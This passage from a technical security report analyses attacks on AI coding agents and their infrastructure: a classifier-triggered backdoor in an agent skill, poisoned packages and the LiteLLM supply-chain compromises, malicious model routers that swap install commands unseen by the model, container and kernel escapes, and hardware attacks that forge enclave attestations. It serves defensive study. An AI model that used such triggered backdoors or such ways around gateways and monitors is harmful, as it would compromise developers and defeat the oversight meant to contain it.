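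3. If p(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a threshold, the skill runs the attacker's code. Otherwise it does its advertised job.

The attacker trains the classifier to give a high score only to a particular combination of ordinary settings, such as one output format with one language. The training data includes near misses, which match all but one of the settings, so that the classifier learns not to give them a high score. Combinations of two or three settings worked best.

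The researchers tested eight models with 0.5 to 7.1 billion parameters. Averaged over eight skills, the attacker's code ran on 97.5% to 99.5% of triggered requests, depending on the model. The share of other requests that the skills handled normally fell by at most 4.2 percentage points, so a test on a few ordinary requests would be unlikely to expose the attack.

Someone who reviews the skill's code finds a call to a classifier but no suspicious condition. But the attack code still has to come from somewhere, so a reviewer might notice an upload function that a file converter doesn't need. Tie and colleagues did not test this or any other defence. They ran their attack in a simulated environment, and it only wrote a harmless marker file.

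A skill's code can act directly, whereas a backdoored main model can only propose actions. The code runs inside the developer's virtual machine, with whatever files and network access are available there, and its actions don't pass through the tool gateway. Her boundary monitor or a lock on outbound traffic could still stop an upload to an unapproved server.

### A permitted command and a hostile package

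The developer's agent has to install a package to fix the build, so the policy must allow an install command. But the command gives only the package's name, and npm packages can include scripts that run during installation. Hostile code may therefore run before the agent uses the package.

OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records that in June 2026 a package called mcp-server-postgres imitated the official MCP server for the PostgreSQL database. On every installation, the imitation ran a script that sent out the machine's host name. The official package's name begins with its publisher's prefix, so an agent that left out the prefix when supplying the name from memory would have installed the imitation.

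Checking the publisher would have caught that package, but not the one described in OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025). In November 2025, a self-spreading program called Sha1-Hulud infected the MCP server of Postman, which makes software for testing web services and is unrelated to Postmark. Postman publishes the server under its own prefix, so someone who had carefully chosen the genuine product could still have installed the infected package, which stole access tokens.

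Isolation helps during installation. If the virtual machine holds no valuable credentials and can reach only approved destinations, the script has little to steal and few places to send it. But the package is also part of the fix, so once the developer accepts the change, her colleagues' computers and the company's production servers will install the package without the agent's restrictions.

### Controls that act before the code runs

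Version pinning is the simplest earlier control. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, and a strict installer rejects anything that differs. A user who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line. Pinning does not help if the pinned version is already hostile, and it delays security fixes until someone updates the file. In the developer's case, the agent may have to edit the lock file to repair the build, so a person should review any change to it.

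A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular key released a file and that nobody has altered it since, so it protects against tampered downloads. It doesn't show that the publisher is honest. The person behind postmark-mcp could have signed version 1.0.16, and an attacker who takes over a publisher's account or key may also be able to produce valid signatures.

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a package. It could have helped a company catch postmark-mcp if the company required Postmark packages to come from Postmark's own repository. Checking the record is useful when a release differs from its public source, but it doesn't catch a hostile change in the source itself, because the record is still accurate. Many packages have no provenance record, and a company that rejects them all may be unable to build its software.

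A waiting period blocks any release until it has been public for a set number of days, in the hope that someone else discovers any problem first. With a seven-day wait, version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have become available on 24 September, one day before Koi's report. A 14-day wait would have kept it out. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless someone approves an exception. It only helps if others notice the attack during the wait, and a skill like the ones Tie and colleagues built could stay unnoticed for months if few people use the trigger.

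The company can also turn off installation scripts. This would have stopped mcp-server-postgres from sending anything during installation, but malicious code elsewhere in a package still runs when somebody uses it. Some legitimate packages also don't work without their installation scripts.

These rules give little protection if the agent can ignore them, so the company could run its own package server, apply the rules there, and block the virtual machine from reaching the public registry. That server is in effect another gateway, and it allows or blocks packages based on the exact file instead of the text of an install command. The company should apply the same rules to the software its gateways run on, since a poisoned release can reach a gateway too, as happened with the model gateway LiteLLM.

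## What happens when the gateway itself is compromised?

LiteLLM is an open-source program that gives other software access to more than 100 language models through a single format. Many companies run it as a model gateway. The security company Wiz found LiteLLM in 36% of the cloud environments in its data (*Three's a Crowd*, 2026). In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, and intruders broke into running copies. Some other gateways are run by strangers who operate them dishonestly from the start.

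Suppose the developer's company uses LiteLLM as its model gateway, and a different program on a different server as its tool gateway.

### What an attacker gains

A gateway needs credentials to work, so whoever takes it over gets all of them. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* lists what a full takeover of LiteLLM exposes, including the administrator's master key, the database password and every provider key. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the key that decrypts them is on the same host. When LiteLLM also acts as a tool gateway, the host holds tokens for the company's internal tools.

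A credential broker adds to this concentration by moving the credentials of all the company's agents out of their virtual machines and onto one server. This usually makes sense because the virtual machines run untrusted code and the server should not, but it is a bad trade if the server is easier to attack than the machines it protects.

An attacker who compromises a model gateway also gets the plain text that passes through it, and copies of that text can end up in places that nobody treats as secret. LiteLLM disclosed a bug of this kind in March 2026. If a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM logged it, including headers that could contain keys in plain text. Administrators with access to the spending logs and anyone with access to the monitoring system could then read those keys.

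The provider and the runtime also trust the gateway. The provider serves a request because it carries a valid key, and the runtime executes a tool call because the call comes from the address in the runtime's settings.

The earlier bound on a corrupted model, E(m) ⊆ A, holds only while the gateway enforces its policy A. An attacker who controls the gateway can ignore A. Let K be the set of credentials on the gateway, and let R(k) be the effects that the outside service permits to anyone who holds credential k. The attacker can then cause any effect in

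⋃ R(k), taken over all k ∈ K.

For example, the tool gateway's policy might allow email only to company addresses. If the email service accepts any address from a holder of the gateway's credential, an attacker on the gateway's server can use that credential to email anyone.

### March 2026: a stolen publishing token

The first LiteLLM attack began in another company's software. Trivy is a scanner that searches programs for known vulnerabilities, and LiteLLM used it as a security check in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages each release. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reconstructs most of the sequence:

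1. In late February, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a configuration mistake in Trivy's own build system and took a privileged token. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, replaced its credentials on 1 March but did not close off all access.
2. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.
3. LiteLLM's pipeline always installed the latest Trivy, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. The malicious scanner ran there and copied the pipeline's credentials.
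4. Those credentials gave the attackers a token for PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the token leaked through Trivy.
5. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7. Thirteen minutes later they published 1.82.8.

Accounts differ on whether the poisoned build published the two versions or the attackers uploaded them by hand. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) points to a direct upload that bypassed its release process. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that Endor Labs found the malicious code was not in LiteLLM's public source, which fits a direct upload.

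The malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, private keys and API keys for model providers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, a domain that LiteLLM does not own. SOCRadar reports that if this failed, the malware created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data there.

### How long the March versions were available

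LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack*, from FutureSearch, whose engineers discovered the malware, puts it at 46. Other accounts give a much longer exposure. Wiz dates the upload to about 8:30 UTC and the quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads, to 11:25. Integrity360, a security company, dates the quarantine to 13:38. lilMONSTER, a consultancy's blog, cites PyPI's report for a figure of 2 hours 32 minutes.

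The longer figures are probably right. According to FutureSearch's investigation log, an engineer downloaded a fresh copy of the malware from PyPI at 11:58. The log has no time zone, but it lists the first symptom at about 10:50. If LiteLLM's upload time is correct, the log's clock cannot have been an hour or more ahead of UTC, because the symptom would then have come before the upload. The package was therefore still available at 11:58 UTC or later, at least 79 minutes after the attackers published it.

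A time-zone mistake could explain the disagreement. Wiz's start time is about two hours earlier than LiteLLM's, and its end time is about two hours earlier than Integrity360's. The 46-minute figure equals the gap between LiteLLM's start and Wiz's end, so it may combine times from two different time zones. Measured in a single time zone, the exposure lasted between two and a half and three hours.

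The download counts differ for a similar reason. Willison (2026) gives FutureSearch's count of 46,996, which covers only the 46-minute window. lilMONSTER relays a total of more than 119,000, which may include downloads of Telnyx, another package in the same campaign. The total for LiteLLM alone is therefore uncertain, but probably higher than 47,000.

Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of victims, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. In August, researchers reconstructed a list of more than 2,500 organisations whose secrets the campaign may have exposed, and press reports linked the list to LiteLLM. SOCRadar analysed records for 2,188 of these organisations and found that 95% appeared in the stolen data before 24 March. Those organisations most likely lost their secrets to the malicious scanner first, so the two LiteLLM versions account for much less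 of the damage than the total of 2,500 suggests.

### Code that runs without LiteLLM

Version 1.82.7 hid its malware in a file that runs when a program loads LiteLLM's proxy. Version 1.82.8 added a second file, litellm_init.pth, which did not need LiteLLM to run at all:

1. The installer copies the package's files into the folder that holds all the Python packages in that environment.
2. Whenever Python starts, it reads every file in this folder whose name ends in ".pth". These files normally list further places to look for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import".
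3. The attackers' line started the credential stealer.

Any Python program in the environment could therefore trigger the malware. Suppose the package that the developer's agent installs to fix the build depends on LiteLLM. Her own code never calls LiteLLM, but the malware runs as soon as the agent starts her Python tests. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Turning off installation scripts would not have helped, because the file runs after installation.

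This method also exposed the attack. The malware started new Python processes, each of which read the same file and started more, until FutureSearch's machine crashed. The company's engineers first suspected a runaway coding agent. Without this bug in the malware, it might have stayed on PyPI much longer.

### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but in October an attacker got past all the new measures. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* describes these measures, which were a separate private repository for releases, signed images, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish.

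LiteLLM published its root-cause analysis on 23 October. The Vanguard USA (2026) relays the sequence:

1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. It contained the master key to a deployment of the company's experimental Agent Platform. The team noticed the mistake and flagged the file's keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used that key to enter the platform and extract a GitHub token. The platform needed the token only to propose code changes, but it belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full access to every repository.
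3. With this access, the attacker ran build jobs that copied out further secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. IT-Administrator explains that the team wanted to deliver bug fixes to customers every day.
5. On 21 October, the attacker used one engineer's token to trigger a release and the other's to approve it. LiteLLM's own pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

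The two-person rule failed because GitHub could check only that two accounts had agreed, and one attacker controlled both. The laptop rule would have been harder to get around with stolen tokens alone, although someone with the owner's access might have been able to remove it.

To contain the leaked key, LiteLLM could have given the platform its own account with permission only to propose changes, which would have made the stolen token much less useful. It could also have checked that each flagged key had stopped working. The March attack began with a similar failure, when Aqua Security replaced its credentials but left some access open.

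The signature did not reveal the attack because the attacker used the pipeline that creates signatures. However, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, the build record listed the source of the container image as "Berri-AI/litellm", while the real repository is "BerriAI/litellm". A customer who required an exact match to the repository name would have rejected the image. In November, LiteLLM switched to signatures that do not depend on a stored key. This removes one key that an attacker could steal, but a hijacked pipeline could presumably still sign a malicious release.

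The malware in version 1.107.0 also ran without LiteLLM. According to The Vanguard USA, Microsoft found that it planted Python startup files. IT-Administrator names the files as cook.pth and sitecustomize.py, and reports LiteLLM's advice that victims delete them before running the package installer. The installer is a Python program, so using it to look for the malware would start the malware again.

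Wiz found that the malware queried the database table in which LiteLLM's proxy stores provider credentials. Socket, another security company, cautioned that such code shows what the attackers wanted but does not prove that they got it from any particular gateway, Help Net Security reports. But about four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz observed the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials and checking which AI models the credentials gave access to, so replacing them the next day would have been too late.

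### The two attacks compared

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | A malicious scanner in the build pipeline | A leaked master key that nobody revoked |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | Probably two and a half to three hours (LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes) | About 1 hour 40 minutes |
| PyPI downloads | 46,996 in 46 minutes, and probably more in total | About 49,000 |
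| Official Docker images | Clean | Malicious under four tags, for up to 2 hours 34 minutes |
| LiteLLM's paid services | Hosted service clean | Private enterprise release clean |

The October times are more consistent. All accounts give 11:39 UTC as the time the package appeared. Wiz puts the quarantine at 13:20, and LiteLLM puts the end of the exposure at 13:23. The count of 49,000 covers only PyPI, so it excludes everyone who received the malware through Docker.

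A Docker image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, and users request it by a name called a tag. In March, customers who ran LiteLLM's official image were safe because its build used fixed versions of every dependency and did not fetch the malicious packages from PyPI. In October, the official image exposed customers to the attack if they downloaded it under the tag "latest", "main-latest" or "main-stable" between 11:46 and 14:20 UTC. LiteLLM normally moves these tags to newer images, so a restart could have brought in the malware without any decision by the customer. Customers who requested an exact older version of the image were safe both times.

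### Flaws in a running gateway

An attacker can exploit an existing flaw in the gateway instead of poisoning a release. Microsoft (2026) described such compromises in August. On one LiteLLM gateway, the intruders collected secrets from the running program and its database, installed cryptocurrency-mining software, and made sure they could return. Microsoft assessed that they probably got in through vulnerabilities in a gateway reachable from outside.

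*Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, describes an SQL injection flaw in the part of LiteLLM that checks incoming keys, in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. In SQL injection, text from a request becomes part of a command to the database. A key check has to process requests from callers it has not yet identified, so a stranger may be able to exploit a flaw there.

LiteLLM disclosed two more flaws that matter for agents. The first, which affected only certain configurations, let outsiders reach management pages without logging in by changing the part of a web request that names the destination server. The second was in the software that starts local MCP tool servers by running a command. It ran any command it received, though LiteLLM pointed out that an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key to exploit this.

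That condition is little reassurance when the attacker can work through an agent. The developer's agent has to reach the model gateway at every step, and its runtime normally holds a key for it. If a line planted in the repository hijacks the agent, the attacker can use that key and connection to attack the gateway. Obsidian Security demonstrated a chain of three flaws that let an ordinary LiteLLM user become an administrator and then run code on the host, and an agent's key may be enough to start such a chain.

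In October 2026 Check Point, another security company, reported two more critical vulnerabilities in LiteLLM. Other kinds of proxy are also at risk: a flaw in a package-cache proxy, which stores copies of packages for internal machines, played a part in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

LiteLLM is far from meeting Anderson's third requirement, that a reference monitor be small enough for complete analysis. The project announced 38 security fixes and 317 bug fixes in July, then 583 bug fixes in September. These fixes are partly a sign of careful maintenance, but nobody can fully verify a program that changes this quickly. A company could put its policy checks in a much smaller program and use LiteLLM only to route requests.

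A seven-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out both the March and October versions, but would also have left a company exposed to the SQL injection for a week after the fix came out. Before making an exception for an urgent fix, the company should compare the package with its public source.

LiteLLM has started sharing fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. It reasons that attackers with AI agents can quickly turn a public fix into an attack. Users of the public version wait longer for those fixes, so the arrangement helps them only if attackers don't discover the flaws independently.

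### A router run by a stranger

Some developers reach models through third-party routers, which are model gateways run by people they may know nothing about. *Your Agent Is Mine* (April 2026) tested 428 of these routers. Nine inserted malicious code into the responses they passed on, and 17 touched credentials the researchers planted as bait.

These are about 2% and 4% of the routers tested. The shares may not apply to established commercial gateways. They could also be too low even for the tested routers, because a router that only copied source code, or waited for a valuable customer before attacking, could have gone undetected.

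If the developer used a malicious router, it could attack her in the following way:

1. The model returns a command to install the package that fixes her build.
2. The router replaces the package's name with that of a malicious one.
3. The runtime receives a well-formed command and runs it inside the virtual machine.
4. The runtime sends the result back through the router, together with the record of the conversation. The router restores the original package name before it forwards the text, so the model receives no sign of the change.

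The attack works without prompt injection or a corrupted model. The model's judgement cannot prevent it, because the change happens after the model has answered.

A bug in LiteLLM suggests that users may be slow to notice altered traffic. For six days in July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM rearranged the requests that Claude Code sent to models on Amazon's Bedrock service. The requests still succeeded and the answers were correct. The only symptoms were that the provider could reuse less of its earlier work and that bills doubled or tripled for the customers who reported the problem. A router that changed only one response in a thousand would not cause even these symptoms.

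*Your Agent Is Mine* also examined three defences that customers can run themselves. The first is a policy gate that blocks any command its rules do not permit. It can stop the swapped package if the rules list approved packages, but not if they allow every install command. The second screens responses for anomalies, which an attacker can try to evade by making the altered command look ordinary. The third is a log that nobody can edit afterwards. It doesn't prevent an attack, but the developer could compare it with the provider's records, if those are available, to find any differences.

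All three check what comes back to the customer, so none can stop the router from reading what the customer sends. The developer would have to avoid such routers or use one whose software she can verify through remote attestation, as Xie and colleagues propose.

### What a correct policy would have done

In both LiteLLM attacks, the malware ran beside the gateway's code without going through its permission checks, so even a perfect policy on tool calls would have made no difference on an infected gateway host. Restricting the host's outbound traffic could have helped. A model gateway needs to contact only its providers and a few internal systems, which would not include models.litellm.cloud, where the March malware sent its data, or litellm.dev, which the October malware used. An administrator might still have approved one of these addresses by mistake, because both look like LiteLLM's own.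 The restriction would also have been weaker on build machines, because they often need access to GitHub, which the March malware could use as a second way to send data out.

If the malicious package had instead reached the developer's virtual machine as a dependency, her tool gateway would have kept working, and the malware could not have accessed the ticket and email credentials on the gateway's server.

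A policy on tool calls also does not cover the gateway's own management pages. The company could have blocked the login bypass by making those pages reachable only from administrators' machines. It could not have blocked the SQL injection this way, because every agent has to reach the key check, so the only real remedy was to update the software.

The policy is most useful against a malicious router if the tool gateway is separate and has not been compromised. If the router changes an email's recipient to an outside address, the tool gateway blocks the call. But if the router alters a call so that it closes a different ticket in the developer's own project, the gateway allows it because she has permission to close that ticket. The swapped package never reaches the tool gateway, so the company needs either a check in front of the shell or a package server that holds only approved packages.

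The company can also reduce R(k), the effects that each credential permits at the outside service. It could ask the model provider to cap spending on the gateway's key, and set the email service to reject messages from the agent's account to recipients outside the company. These limits still work after an attacker takes over the gateway, because they run on machines the gateway does not control.

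## What survives a compromised operating system, hypervisor or processor?

The LiteLLM malware ran as an ordinary program beside the gateway. An attacker can also take over the kernel underneath it. No program can defend itself against its own kernel, because the kernel loads the program, controls its memory and carries all its messages. On the company's tool gateway server, a hostile kernel could do three things:

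- It could read the ticket and email credentials. The gateway needs a password in readable form when it uses it, and the kernel can read that memory. Kodathala's gateway encrypts its stored secrets but, like LiteLLM, keeps the decryption key on the same server.
- It could change verdicts, either by altering "refuse" to "allow" in memory or by sending its own request with a stolen credential.
- It could rewrite the log, since every write to the disk passes through it.

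The gateway cannot reliably detect a compromise in the layers beneath it by checking itself. To hash its own program file, it relies on the kernel to read the file, and a compromised kernel can return a clean copy while a different version runs. A hypervisor has similar power over the kernels it runs, and the processor has power over both. A defence against a compromised layer therefore has to run somewhere that layer does not control.

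This limits designs that rely on the kernel for enforcement. Son's gateway runs inside the kernel, where the agent's process cannot reach it, but a kernel exploit would compromise it directly. Son therefore excludes such exploits from the threat model. The kernel has about 194,000 lines of Rust, far too many for the complete analysis that Anderson required.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes a governance layer that uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checking programs inside the kernel. Before a tool starts, the layer installs a list of the system calls the tool may make. Any program the tool starts inherits the list, so a script cannot escape it by launching another script. But an attacker who controls the kernel can remove the checks.

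### The kernel inside the agent's virtual machine

If the package that the developer's agent installs exploits a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel, the attacker controls the source code, the agent's memory files, the runtime and the runtime's key for the model gateway. Any defence inside the virtual machine also fails, including guardrail libraries and system-call tracers.

The defences outside the virtual machine keep working. The boundary monitor still receives network requests and changes to the shared directory, because both have to leave the virtual machine. The tool gateway still applies its policy, and the credential broker still keeps the ticket and email credentials on the gateway's server. The attacker, like a backdoored model, can cause only the effects that the policy allows through the tool gateway.

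With aiAuthZ, the attacker also depends on the developer continuing to sign requests. The attacker can copy the identifier of her latest signed request from the runtime and attach it to tool calls. But that identifier expires, and the attacker cannot sign a new request if the developer's client and signing key are outside the virtual machine.

The gateway's log still accurately records the calls it received, but it lists the attacker's calls under the developer's session and contains nothing about what happened inside the virtual machine.

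### Containers and virtual machines

Many agents run in containers instead. A container is a group of processes that get their own view of the files, the network and the other running programs. It starts quickly and uses little memory because it shares the host's kernel. An attacker who takes over the kernel from inside a container therefore controls the whole host. An attacker who takes over the kernel of a virtual machine normally needs a further flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host.

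Some container escapes don't even need a flaw in the kernel. In November 2025, the maintainers of runc, the program that Docker and many other systems use to start containers, disclosed a flaw in runc itself (CVE-2025-31133):

1. When a container starts, runc hides certain sensitive kernel files by covering each one with /dev/null, an empty device file.
2. It did not properly check that the file it used was the real /dev/null. An attacker who could interfere at this moment could replace it with a link to another kernel file.
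3. The container then received write access to that other file. One possible target names the program that the kernel runs when a process crashes.
4. The attacker could enter a program of their own there and make a process crash. The host's kernel would then run the attacker's program with full administrator rights.

The attacker had to influence how a container started, for example through a malicious image, so the flaw was of little use to code confined in a container already running. But coding agents often build and start containers from files in a repository, which could give an attacker that influence. If the developer's agent did this inside her virtual machine, the escape would reach only that machine's kernel.

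Virtual machines also have flaws. In March 2025, Broadcom fixed three in its VMware products that attackers had apparently already exploited. One of them (CVE-2025-22224) let someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine run code in the host process that operates it. A virtual machine is still the better choice for an agent that runs unknown packages, because a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel does not by itself expose the host.

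### The agent host and its hypervisor

If the attacker escapes from the virtual machine and takes over the developer's computer, the boundary monitor no longer protects anything, because it runs on that computer. The attacker can also read the developer's signing key and sign new requests in her name at any time.

The tool gateway still blocks calls that the developer is not allowed to make. The broker's credentials remain on the other server, and the company can end the attacker's access to them by revoking her signing key. The log records every request made with that key, but it cannot show which ones came from the attacker.

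The developer's computer also holds her personal logins. If she reads her email in a browser, the attacker can use that session to send email to any address without going through the tool gateway. In the earlier notation, her browser is a path in P(r) outside M. The broker protects only the credentials the agent uses, so it doesn't protect these logins.

Her approval also becomes unreliable, because the attacker can display a harmless request and submit a different one. Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC*, tested a related attack on the web page from which an operator supervises agents. An attacker who had taken over the browser sent a command within the permitted limits. The system detected that the page had never requested the command and ended the session, but only after carrying the command out. Preventing this would require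 the operator to confirm each action on a separate device, which Metere leaves to future work.

These protections depend on the gateway running on different physical hardware from the agent. If the company runs the agent and the tool gateway as two virtual machines on one server, an attacker who takes over the server's hypervisor controls both.

### The gateway host

A compromised kernel on the gateway's server exposes every user's signing key and the credentials of every agent the gateway serves. The broker and the off-host policy then protect nothing. The boundary monitor on the developer's computer still confines her virtual machine, but it cannot restrict what the gateway's server does. As with a poisoned release, only the limits set at the email service and other outside systems remain.

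The attacker can also rewrite the log and recompute its whole hash chain, so the company may be unable to work out afterwards what the gateway did. But the attacker cannot change an external anchor, which is a copy of the latest hash on another machine. If the server sent its latest hash there at noon, comparing the log with that copy reveals any later change to entries written before noon, because the attacker cannot find a different history that produces the same hash.

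The copy does not protect entries written after it. If the server sends its hash every ten minutes, most recently at 12:00, and an attacker takes over at 12:07, the attacker can rewrite the last seven minutes of true entries and invent all later ones. If the server sent the entries as well as the hash, the company could recover the original entries and not only detect the change. The gateway must be able to add to the outside store but not delete from it, because the attacker gains the gateway's permissions.

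Even a perfect log of the gateway's decisions would omit any emails an attacker sent from another computer with the stolen credential. Only the email service would record those messages, so after a break-in the company needs to compare the service's records with the gateway's log.

A log's chain can also break at a restart. Son's kernel gateway starts a new chain each time, so the chain itself does not connect one session's records to the next. Son proposes saving the latest hash to permanent storage with every decision, which would add about one millisecond to each. This would link sessions across ordinary restarts, but it would not stop a hostile kernel, which also controls the local disk.

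### Remote attestation, step by step

None of these measures lets a gateway keep secrets on a host that an attacker controls. A trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, is designed for this situation. It is a region that the processor isolates so that the operating system and hypervisor should be unable to read or alter it. A distant client also needs to know which program is inside, and remote attestation provides the evidence. Xie and colleagues describe it as follows:

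1. The platform loads a program into the enclave and computes a measurement m, which is a hash of the exact program image.
2. The client sends a nonce n. The enclave has a certificate for its encrypted connection and computes the certificate's hash, c.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains m, n and c. The signature traces back to the platform's vendor.
4. The client checks the signature and confirms that the enclave is not in debugging mode. It sends its data only if all three values match what it expects:

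m = m\*, n = n′ and c = c′

Here m\* is the measurement of the program the client wants, n′ is the nonce the client has just sent, and c′ is the hash of the certificate on the client's current connection.

Without a nonce, the host could replay a genuine statement from an earlier session. If the statement did not contain the certificate's hash, the host could read the client's traffic and pass on a genuine statement from an enclave elsewhere. Some attested gateways let the client check the proof only after sending its prompt, so a failed check comes too late to keep the prompt secret.

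Attestation proves which code runs, but not that the code is good. If the company had run the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 in an enclave, the hardware would have signed an accurate measurement of it, and the enclave would have protected the malware's memory from inspection. The expected measurement m\* is therefore useful only if someone has reviewed the source code and confirmed that building it produces the same measurement.

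### AEGIS, a model gateway with an enclave

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues applied this method to the model gateway. Their system, AEGIS, assumes that the gateway's operator is malicious and controls the host. It would also help against an outsider who broke into an honest operator's host.

Putting a whole gateway into the enclave would protect the text, but the program would be too large and change too often for customers to review. AEGIS moves only three functions into the enclave: the end of the client's encrypted connection, the code that relays requests and responses, and the list of permitted provider addresses. Login checks, account selection, billing and stored provider keys stay on the host. The developer's request would travel like this:

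1. A small program on her computer checks the enclave's statement and then sends the encrypted request.
2. The enclave asks the host which account to use, without revealing the request's text. The host replies with the name of a provider and the key for the account.
3. The enclave looks up the provider's address in its own list, attaches the key and forwards the text unchanged. The host cannot supply an address, so it cannot redirect the request to a server of its own.
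4. The response returns through the enclave unchanged. The host learns the number of tokens for billing, but not the text.

The AEGIS code that handles the text is 851 lines long. A broader count gives 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source gateway. Both counts exclude the enclave toolkit, base image and compiler, which also have to be sound.

To test whether customers could review the code, the researchers planted ten faults in it and asked two coding agents to find them. One agent found eight and the other found all ten. Neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the faults themselves, and a hostile author would try harder to hide one.

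Xie and colleagues tested four attacks by a malicious gateway:

- It rewrites a tool call in the model's response.
- It replaces a package name in an install command with that of a malicious package.
- It makes such changes only when a trigger appears, so that ordinary tests miss them.
- It searches the traffic for passwords and keys and copies them.

All four attacks succeeded on an ordinary gateway and failed on AEGIS. This follows from the design, because every attack needs readable text and the host no longer has it. The tests therefore mainly confirm that the implementation matches the design.

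For small requests, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds. The same relay running as an ordinary program added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for about 2 of that. The delay rises with request size, to 52 milliseconds at one megabyte and 183 at four. A model usually takes about a second to answer, so the developer would hardly notice the delay.

### What AEGIS leaves exposed

AEGIS leaves the provider keys on the host, so an attacker who breaks into the company's model gateway can use the company's accounts with its providers, although the developer's source code stays secret. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting the keys so that only the enclave can read them, but their prototype doesn't do this.

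The host can also block requests and observe the size and timing of encrypted messages. Models send their responses in small pieces, and Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed text from the lengths of those pieces. AEGIS does not add padding to hide these lengths.

AEGIS is not designed to stop physical attacks on the enclave or leaks through the processor's internal behaviour. It also delivers harmful commands from the model or the provider unchanged, because its design assumes that both are honest. An attacker who controls the developer's computer can read the text there before the small program encrypts it.

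The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon's virtualisation layer separates the enclave from the customer's rented machine. AEGIS therefore protects the developer from whoever rents that machine, but the developer still has to trust Amazon.

Customers are supposed to review and rebuild each new version of the enclave's code. They can instead accept any measurement signed by a key they already trust, but this doesn't protect them if an attacker hijacks the release process, as happened to LiteLLM in October. AEGIS also records releases in a public log, which should make it difficult for the operator to secretly give one customer a different version, but would not show that a public version was safe.

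Protecting the company's tool gateway in the same way would be harder, because the gateway has to keep track of which nonces it has accepted, how many calls each user has made and what the current policy is. An enclave relies on the host to store such data. Even if the data is encrypted, a hostile host can return an old copy, perhaps one with a permission the company has since withdrawn. AEGIS avoids this problem because its enclave keeps nothing from one request to the next. A tool gateway would need a trustworthy way to detect old data, such as a counter that only goes up.

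### Attacks on the enclave's memory

Attestation relies on Anderson's assumption that the hardware works properly, and two recent attacks show how that assumption can fail. Both use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker fits between the processor and a memory module. Intel has two enclave technologies, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects whole virtual machines.

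| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5, a newer type |
| Cost of the equipment | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Physical access to the server | Physical access and a modified operating system kernel |
| Method | Redirects memory addresses | Records encrypted memory traffic |
| Effect on Intel | Attacker can read and alter SGX enclave memory | Attacker can forge SGX and TDX attestations |
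| Effect on AMD | Attacker can falsify SEV-SNP attestations | Attacker can extract signing keys from a protected virtual machine |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack, according to TechRadar's *Battering down the doors*. Keysight (2025) explains that the attack's circuit board behaves normally while the computer starts, so it passes the checks made at that stage. It then changes two address lines so that two addresses lead to the same memory cell. The attacker can use one address to copy or replace the encrypted contents of the other. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects all systems with DDR4 memory, particularly those that run protected workloads in public clouds.

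TEE.fail only listens. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, used second-hand parts and an old logic analyser, a device that records electrical signals. They exploited the fact that Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same place always produces the same encrypted value:

1. The attacker modifies the operating system so that the enclave's data passes through the memory module under observation.
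2. The enclave signs an attestation. The calculation splits its secret key into small chunks and uses each chunk to look up an entry in a table.
3. The attacker has already recorded the encrypted form of every table entry. Each lookup therefore reveals which entry the enclave read, and with it one chunk of the key.
4. After a single signature, the attacker has enough chunks to reconstruct the key.

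With this key, the attacker can sign a statement that any program is running in a genuine Intel enclave. A fake gateway could report the expected measurement m\*, include the client's nonce and name its own certificate. All the client's checks would pass, even though the gateway was running on an unprotected computer. The attacker can use the stolen key on a different machine, so one compromised machine can endanger any client that accepts every up-to-date Intel processor.

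Chuang and colleagues also passed the attestation check for Nvidia's protected graphics processors while running an unprotected workload, by presenting another computer's attestation as their own. The result shows a weakness in how the checks are combined, but they did not break Nvidia's hardware.

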